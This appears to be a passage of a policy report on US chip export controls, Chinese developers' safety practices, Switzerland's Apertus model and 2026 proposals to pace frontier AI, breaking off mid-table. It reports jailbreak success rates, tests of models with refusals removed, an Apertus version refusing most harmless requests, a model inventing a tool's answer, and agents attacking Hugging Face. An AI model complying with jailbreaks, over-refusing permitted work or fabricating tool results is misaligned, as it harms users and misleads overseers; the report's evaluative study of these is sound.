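Chinese developers have close rivals at home and abroad, and since 2022 the US government has restricted the advanced chips they can buy. OpenAI and xAI neglected some safety work even though they had plenty of chips, so a chip shortage is not the only possible cause when Chinese developers do the same. Rivalry, Chinese law and the developers' practice of letting anyone download their models could also be causes.

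### Four years of controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to China (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could no longer sell its A100 and H100 there without a licence. It designed two substitutes, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so stayed within the limits.

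BIS closed that gap a year later. It replaced the connection speed test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which was poor at training models but good at running them. Somala objected in *Ban the H20* that the controls still aimed mainly at training, although running models was becoming more important to progress. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

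Two rules from the last weeks of the Biden administration went further. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in December 2024. This made it harder for Chinese companies to produce their own chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and caps for many others. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

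In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls by moving some chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register, let a seller ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it shipped to US customers. The change gave Nvidia a chance to sell its H200 in China, but disagreements over terms in both countries held up shipments, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

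Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not buy. The 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China but did not specify whether renting counted, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

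BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with exceptions for some US companies. Chips already in place can fall under the rule if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get permission.

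According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. The larger data-centre company in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which founded TikTok, so a generous reading of the exemption could allow much of the computing the rule is meant to restrict.

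### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Some of the chips in China arrived before US export rules covered them. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which BIS had banned from export to China in 2023. The Straits Times reports that the company has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether any were subject to export bans.

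ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the share at 24 percent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. These figures are rough, and in April ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third. Rented chips matter more than their share suggests because they sit in large clusters, which developers need to train the strongest models. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use for such training, or about 1.2 million H100s' worth. That implies a total of about 3.6 million H100s' worth in November 2026, about twice all the compute that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025. China's total supply, including chips in smaller clusters, is larger.

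Chinese companies also make their own chips, of which Huawei's Ascend line is the best known. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that these chips run finished models well but struggle with training. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models for customers on Ascend chips. But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek still trained its V4 model, released in April 2026, on Nvidia chips, although Huawei said that its own chips did some of the work. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

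Smuggling makes up for part of Chinese developers' chip shortage. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed recent models on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Chinese companies cannot legally import those chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them.

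Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its report on V3.2, the predecessor of V4, the company blamed the model's narrower knowledge of the world on using less compute in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its own just to meet customers' demands.

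DeepSeek put off training models that generate images and video because it lacked compute and cash, according to Chinese press reports relayed by ChinaTalk. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has released a major model about every six months. It expects the time between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. A source told the newspaper that the computing capacity available in China could not make up the loss.

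Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax, a competitor, spent slightly less than that on all its research compute over twelve months.

### What the developers publish about safety

DeepSeek has tested its models for safety and published the results at least once. In its paper on the R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, the company rated R1's safety without external filters as moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as much safer with DeepSeek's filters.

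The V4 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), followed seven months later. Its table of contents lists evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but no section on safety. DeepSeek could have afforded a safety evaluation on the scale of the one for R1. It paid people to compare V4's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks, and surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers about using V4 for programming. It may have run a safety evaluation without publishing it, but a shortage of chips cannot explain why it left the results out.

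Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to publish a full one in July 2026. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got F grades for risk assessment. Export controls are not needed to explain those grades, because the French developer Mistral also got an F and can buy any Nvidia chip.

Other Chinese organisations have done some of the missing safety work. In July 2025 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework with thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against it. None crossed a "red line", but many reached a lower warning level for persuading and manipulating people. Concordia AI later started a platform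 that regularly compares the risks of Chinese, American and European models.

Concordia AI has far fewer chips than the companies whose models it tests. If it has enough to check a model for dangerous abilities, DeepSeek and Alibaba do too. They may not have enough for safety work that needs more computing power, such as monitoring agents around the clock or researching how to control future models.

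A rough calculation supports the same conclusion for basic tests. The November rule lets a foreign data centre rent a Chinese company up to about 750 H100s without a licence. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 750 of them provide about $13 million worth of computing a year, more than a $10 million set of tests would need. The rule can hardly stop a developer from running such tests, but the developer might prefer to use those chips to train its next model.

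### What government testers found

Governments have mostly tested the capabilities of Chinese models, and only sometimes their safeguards. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's latest model a few days after its July launch. They asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

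| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The table's figures for the browser flaws come partly from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack on the network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and badly protected systems.

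Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is a serious finding about Moonshot, but the test does not show how much better American safeguards are, because the testers turned those off to measure what the US models could do.

In September 2025, CAISI compared models' safeguards using a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's training. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. Even so, it is hard to produce such a large difference through the choice of questions, and DeepSeek's own tests had found that R1 relied heavily on filters outside the model.

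### What could explain the gaps

Published accounts of the chip shortage describe late models, postponed features and cancelled rental deals, but no safety test that a Chinese developer dropped for lack of chips. Scarcity may still have had an effect, since safety work that nobody planned would not appear in these accounts. But they provide no direct evidence that scarce compute reduces safety work, even though such evidence should be easiest to find among Chinese developers.

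Domestic rivalry is at least as plausible a cause. During 2025, DeepSeek lost its lead in China, and important researchers left for Tencent, ByteDance and other companies. When it released V4, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax each fell 9 percent in a day. In the same period, DeepSeek was recruiting graduates in Chinese for a new marketing unit, according to press reports that ChinaTalk translated. A company that can hire marketers could also hire people to test for dangerous abilities, but as with the American cases, no document shows a manager choosing marketers over testers.

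Chinese law also leads developers to focus on different tests. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly concern content, including political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy.

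Answering 2,000 questions takes very little compute, so a shortage of chips doesn't force any developer to skip this test. But a Chinese developer can comply fully with the law and still get an F for risk assessment abroad, because the test catches few of the risks that worried the British and American testers, such as a model that attacks a network on request. The 2023 rules also don't cover models used only by a company's own staff, because they apply to services for the public in China.

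DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download, change and run them. Users can remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out, and the developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, however many chips it has. DeepSeek's filters made R1 much safer in the company's own tests, but they do not automatically come with the download. An American company that released its weights would have the same problem.

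A shortage of chips might encourage developers to release their models openly, and so reduce safety indirectly. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can let other companies run its model and still gain users and influence. According to a Chinese blogger quoted by ChinaTalk, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was a good model that suffered from a lack of chips to run it. But by the spring of 2026, when chips were still scarce, several Chinese developers had begun to keep their models closed, while DeepSeek published V4 under a very permissive licence. Business plans and ideals seem to explain this difference better than chip supplies do.

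One safety advantage of open weights is that outsiders can test a model without the developer's help. CAISI (2026), for example, ran V4 on rented Nvidia chips. Outsiders can find faults this way but cannot recall the model afterwards.

### Whether a longer lead buys time

Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for combining chip controls with safety. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants developers in democratic countries to slow down together, but only as far as their lead over China allows. He thinks that if they slowed more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them and could endanger national security. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and remote access, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

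Estimates of the lead vary.

| Who measured | What they compared | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro with leading US models, on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading open-weight models with closed ones, on hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with leading US models, in five fields | About 8 months |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives the British figures. CAISI included non-public tests, and V4 did worse on them than on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's trend lines show the gap growing, whereas an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, according to The Decoder. Either way, the controls have not given the US a lead of several years.

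The November rule could extend the lead. ChinaTalk calculates that each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay the country's supply of compute for training the strongest models by just over a month by the end of 2028. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute. Enforcement is the largest uncertainty, because BIS can grant licences case by case without giving reasons and past controls have been evaded. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

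Those six months are a gap in compute. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower, because followers can copy the leaders, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to such efforts by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, but The Business Times' sources said that American defences against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai.

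Copying also affects how long American companies could pause without losing first place. A Chinese model that matches an American one from eight months ago is eight months behind if American companies keep advancing. If they slowed down, Chinese developers who learn partly from American models would have less to copy and might slow down as well. American companies could then pause for longer than the measured gap and stay ahead. If Chinese developers can advance just as quickly by themselves, the pause could last only about as long as the gap.

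Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of four to eight months plus another six gives 10 to 14 months. That estimate is generous because it treats months of compute as months of capability, and even so, American developers could barely delay for one year before losing the lead entirely. They would also have to delay together, because a lead over China does not help Anthropic if OpenAI is a few weeks behind it.

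So far there is little sign that anyone in Washington wants to use the US lead to slow down for safety. President Trump said that the United States was ahead but still rejected a slowdown, because "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks cited the success of Kimi K3 to argue that the country could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation. They described the race differently but reached the same conclusion, so a longer lead might not change their position.

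Anthropic's six-week delay would be much shorter than the gap. The company announced the delay eleven days after the new rule took effect, but nothing published links the two. Controls may make slowing down less risky for American developers, but a company or government still has to choose to do it.

### Whether controls harden the rivalry

The Chinese government presents the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The same document calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk. Beijing thus objects to the chip controls but not to safety rules in general, and it wants all countries to have an equal say in writing those rules.

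State media took a harsher tone in September 2026. The Global Times, a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to a passage quoted in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Amodei had asked for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls in the same period, which made it easier for critics to make this accusation. If Chinese officials believe that American calls for caution are meant to preserve an American advantage, they have less reason to accept any agreement that results from those calls.

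The controls have also strengthened the case in China for self-sufficiency. DeepSeek's attempt to move its training to Huawei chips was one reason V4 arrived late, and probably led to a failed training run in 2025. In ChinaTalk's view, the company faced stronger national expectations to prove Chinese chips than any of its competitors did. In this case, political rivalry took up engineers' time that could have gone to other work, including safety.

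It is much less clear that easing the controls would soften the rivalry. The Trump administration partially eased them in January 2026 by agreeing to H200 sales. By April, disputes on both sides had stalled the shipments, and DeepSeek had withheld early access to V4 from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. Chinese leaders wanted domestic chips long before 2022 and would probably still want them if BIS repealed every rule, since a later president could bring the rules back.

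Tighter controls have not ended contact between the two governments. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the United States issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. The meeting concerned a fragile trade truce, so it is weak evidence about whether the two governments could agree on AI safety.

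While Chinese developers depend on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the US government can learn something about who uses the chips by questioning data centres about their customers. It would lose that source of information if those developers switched to training on Huawei chips at home. Any agreement to limit AI development needs a way to check compliance, and that would be harder to design for chips that only one side makes and counts.

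### Whether slower Chinese releases reduce the danger

Controls could also help by delaying models that have weak safeguards. The best evidence is the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but it could now arrive in the first quarter of 2027 or later. One source attributed the delay partly to defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could lengthen it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the rule would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

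A delay is most valuable for models that others can download and strip of safeguards. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that "cyber defenders have a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 six months late, hospitals and small companies have six more months to repair their systems, even if Moonshot does no additional safety work.

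But this delay differs from the pauses that advocates of pacing want. A developer that pauses by choice keeps its chips and can use them to study its model, whereas Moonshot would lose the chips, and its managers would have good reason to use the rest to catch up. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, more expensive compute makes developers safer only when extra performance reduces safety enough, and even that result assumes that the price rises for everyone.

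Developers also respond to the chip shortage by building models that need less computation. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches others with about three to four times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that when V4 Pro works with very long texts, it needs 27 percent as much computation for each new piece of text as its predecessor did. DeepSeek publishes the methods behind such savings, so developers with many more chips can use them too. A control that slows one Chinese model may therefore help every developer get more from its compute a year later.

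Open models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents in July. Chinese models still trail American ones on hacking tests, and Semafor judged that the open Chinese models of July were not yet capable enough to do much damage.

Mint reports that if Chinese customers lose access to chips in Malaysia, the capacity could go to American companies, which are struggling to build enough data centres at home. The rule would then move compute from developers that are months behind to those training the world's most capable models. Whether that makes a disaster less likely depends on how much more careful the American companies are and whether they use the extra chips for anything besides speeding up development.

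## Publicly funded compute: Switzerland's Apertus and countries with few data centres

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had no competitor to beat to market. When version 1.5 came out in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). Apertus should have fewer gaps in its safety work than commercial developers have if haste explains those gaps, and more if a shortage of chips does.

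### Who paid, and for how much compute

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, added 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Companies and donors contribute smaller sums.

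Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the first 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips. For version 1.5, the developers continued training the existing models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours for that whole project. At $2 an hour, this is worth $18 million, about an eighth of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The developers also had to share Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. For about two weeks, another user needed the whole machine, and the developers could train only at night and at weekends.

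### How good the model is

Xu and colleagues compared the larger Apertus model with open models from Google and Alibaba that have less than half as many parameters. The scores are percentages, and none of the models used a separate reasoning mode.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Google's Gemma 4 31B | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
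| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved a great deal in a year but still trails on every row of the table, including the one about Switzerland. It does much better at translating into Romansh, the smallest of the country's four national languages. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

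Compute explains only part of this. The first 70B Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations to train, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26, which is less than about 15 times as many. Apertus was also trained without data that commercial developers use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that the lack of such data limits the performance of any fully open model.

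By September 2026, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its developers knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents. Liip, a Zurich agency, had tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not yet used it for a client. The developers plan to release version 2.0 in 2027.

### Legal and safety checks

The developers left out web pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, and they applied the blocks in force in January 2025 to copies of the web collected earlier. They also filtered out personal information and toxic text, and used a training method that skips some words in each passage to make it harder for the model to memorize long passages. To test this method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. The models closely reproduced only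 22 of the 10,672 extracts, all from works that also appear widely on the web, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays.

Apertus has a published charter of values and a training data summary that follows the European Commission's template. Its weights, code and data are also public, so outsiders can check most of the claims in these documents.

Anyone can download Apertus and train away its refusals, so the developers made versions with the refusals removed and tested what those could help with. They wrote test conversations by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They also gave early access to Spiez Lab, a federal laboratory, for tests on weapons; to the company Orange Cyberdefense for tests on hacking; and to the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus for tests on overall risk. A single finding could have blocked the release if it was serious enough.

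Without refusals, the models wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none was detailed enough to follow or added anything to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the model much less useful for hacking than other common open models. The weapons tests did not cover making biological or nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a home attacker could not obtain the equipment or components. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a main concern for a model of this size.

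Apertus does worse when its refusals are in place and a user tries to get around them. On a standard set of harmful requests, many using human-written jailbreaks, attempts succeeded 26.5 percent of the time against the 8B model and 29.1 percent against the 70B. The rate was 39.2 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 1.6 percent for a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against misuse is "capability limitations, rather than alignment".

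### More safety work, or less to guard against?

Apertus's developers were not racing competitors, yet the model resists jailbreaks far less well than a Qwen model from Alibaba, which has close rivals and too few chips. Neither haste nor a shortage of chips explains the difference. For version 1.0, the Apertus developers chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance, because users can remove it from an open model, and left protection to whoever deploys it. Alibaba also publishes Qwen's weights but evidently made a different choice. The Apertus team trained version 1.5 to refuse more, but the result was crude, with the 8B model's refusals on a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rising from 3.6 to 81.5 percent.

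The project did more than most companies in other respects. It gave up useful training data and published methods that a competitor could copy. A company that must win customers would find it hard to do either. A month before releasing version 1.5, the project let 15 organisations test the models for technical faults. One, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model could keep writing after calling an outside tool and make up the tool's answer. The developers fixed this before the release.

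Freedom from the race seems to have led to legal caution and openness more than to protection against misuse. The weapons and hacking results were reassuring mostly because the model is weak, so they don't show how the team would handle a model that could help an attacker.

The gaps in Apertus's testing mostly don't come from a shortage of chips. The developers left out a benchmark on emotional attachment to AI because they had not connected it to their testing software in time, which is a shortage of staff time. They released version 1.5 in July but did not publish the detailed safety results until October, although writing a report takes hardly any compute.

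### Which safety work needs many chips

With its weights compressed, the 70B model runs on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a small university group can question it, remove its refusals or study its internal activity. Researchers have already trained simple detectors, called probes, on the 8B model's internal activity. One of these probes can detect that the model is about to start repeating itself before the repetition appears in the text.

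Experiments that change how a model learns cost far more. The costs in the table are based on the GPU-hours that the Apertus developers recorded, at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the 8B model | 225,000 | $450,000 |
| Further training of the 70B model | 1.5 million | $3 million |
| Training the 70B model from scratch | 6 million | $12 million |

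To test whether leaving certain material out of training makes a model safer, a researcher needs at least two runs, one with the material and one without. That doubles each figure. Experiments with less data need less compute, but their results may not hold for a fully trained model.

Testing a frontier model at length is expensive in a different way. An agent may work for hours on one task, and testers need many attempts because the results vary. A closed model runs on the developer's chips, so outside testers need permission and money more than hardware. If the model is open, they must find the chips themselves. Storing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

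### Compute for independent researchers

The Swiss AI Initiative also supplies compute to other academics. It allocated 8.5 million GPU-hours in its third call for large projects, according to EPFL. That equals about 970 chips running for a year, or 9 percent of Alps' annual capacity. The chips xAI had at the end of 2025 could do the same work in roughly 14 hours.

EPFL states in its 2026 call that projects last a year and may request more than 500,000 GPU-hours. That number of hours would be enough for one comparison between two versions of the 8B model. The same comparison with the 70B model would take 3 million GPU-hours, over a third of the total allocated in the third call. Applicants can get money for staff and research costs only in exceptional cases, up to 200,000 francs, so a team might receive computing time but lack the staff to use it.

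The programme supports open AI research in general, and a proposal can qualify by advancing AI's core capabilities. Nothing reserves a share for safety.

The shortage of compute therefore limits what independent researchers can check. They can repeat most tests of finished models, but they can rarely repeat a developer's training experiments at full size, so they have to study smaller models and hope the findings carry over. More public chips would help with this, but METR and other outside testers would still need the developer's consent to inspect a closed model.

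### Where the data centres are

Most countries have far less compute than Switzerland. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) surveys nine cloud companies that together have about 70 percent of the world market. It examines where the AI data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies make the chips.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the equipment for training models.

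The survey counts regions rather than chips. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, so a country among the 33 could have very little compute. The survey also covers only public clouds, which leaves out national supercomputers like Alps and private sites like Colossus 2, so a country outside the 33 could have some compute of its own.

By the survey's three measures, the Alps supercomputer is in Switzerland and belongs to a Swiss institution, but its chips come from Nvidia. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell products that promise governments more control over their AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

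Researchers in a country without data centres can still test most models over the internet. A shortage of chips may matter less there than a lack of attention to local languages. Apertus refused fewer requests about weapons in Serbian, which its team chose as an example of a language with little training data. In Serbian, it also failed to warn consistently against dangerous health advice and more readily accepted that a real person had been in a lawsuit that never happened. The testers found these problems by talking to the model. Checking other neglected languages would require people who speak them and a modest amount of computing.

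### Would public compute add another racer?

Public compute could add another competitor to the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra firms make the race more dangerous, but a public project that puts safety first can make private firms more careful.

Apertus is too far behind for either effect to be large, but that could change. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list larger models first among their future directions, and CSCS expects increasingly capable versions over the coming years. Within weeks of the first version's launch, some users called it "unusable" compared with commercial chatbots. A government that pays for a national model will probably hear the same complaint and feel pressure to close the gap. Apertus is also released with its full training recipe, so a better version would help any developer that wanted to copy it, including those that are careless about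 safety.

Governments can avoid much of this by giving compute to people who test and study models instead of using it to build a flagship model of their own. The two uses compete for the same chips. Apertus 1.5's allocation was slightly larger than the total the Swiss programme gave out in its third call, although the two figures may overlap. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about how Switzerland divides its public compute.

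## Proposals of 2026 to slow development, and the objections

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading developers did so. The signers, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

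Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that change is much of his case for slowing down.

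### The employees' letter and the September plan

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world needs the option to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. Employees of several developers asked for the same option in a July 28 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needed them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

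The cautious wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. According to a rough count relayed by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the early signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them, but xAI was not represented. The letter had 1,324 signers by August 2, according to Willison (2026).

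Amodei asked for more on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower gains in capability and proposed three steps.

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
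3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to bringing in outside evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Infobae points out that this lets outsiders watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

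Checkpoints could limit progress. In an example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before its developer trains it further or releases it. Developers could also limit training compute, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely.

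### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. In the one-page accord, the companies commit to four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
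3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the internal and external reports.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's commitments at length. They contain no waiting period, capability threshold or limit on how quickly a company may train or release models, so a company could put all four layers in place and still double its pace.

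The accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei described it as only "a start". The accord extended one part of Amodei's plan, outside checking, to his main American competitors, but left out the slowdown.

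### The November principles

On November 30 Amodei proposed principles for a law that would cover only frontier companies. The table lists these principles, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, next to what Anthropic was already doing.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
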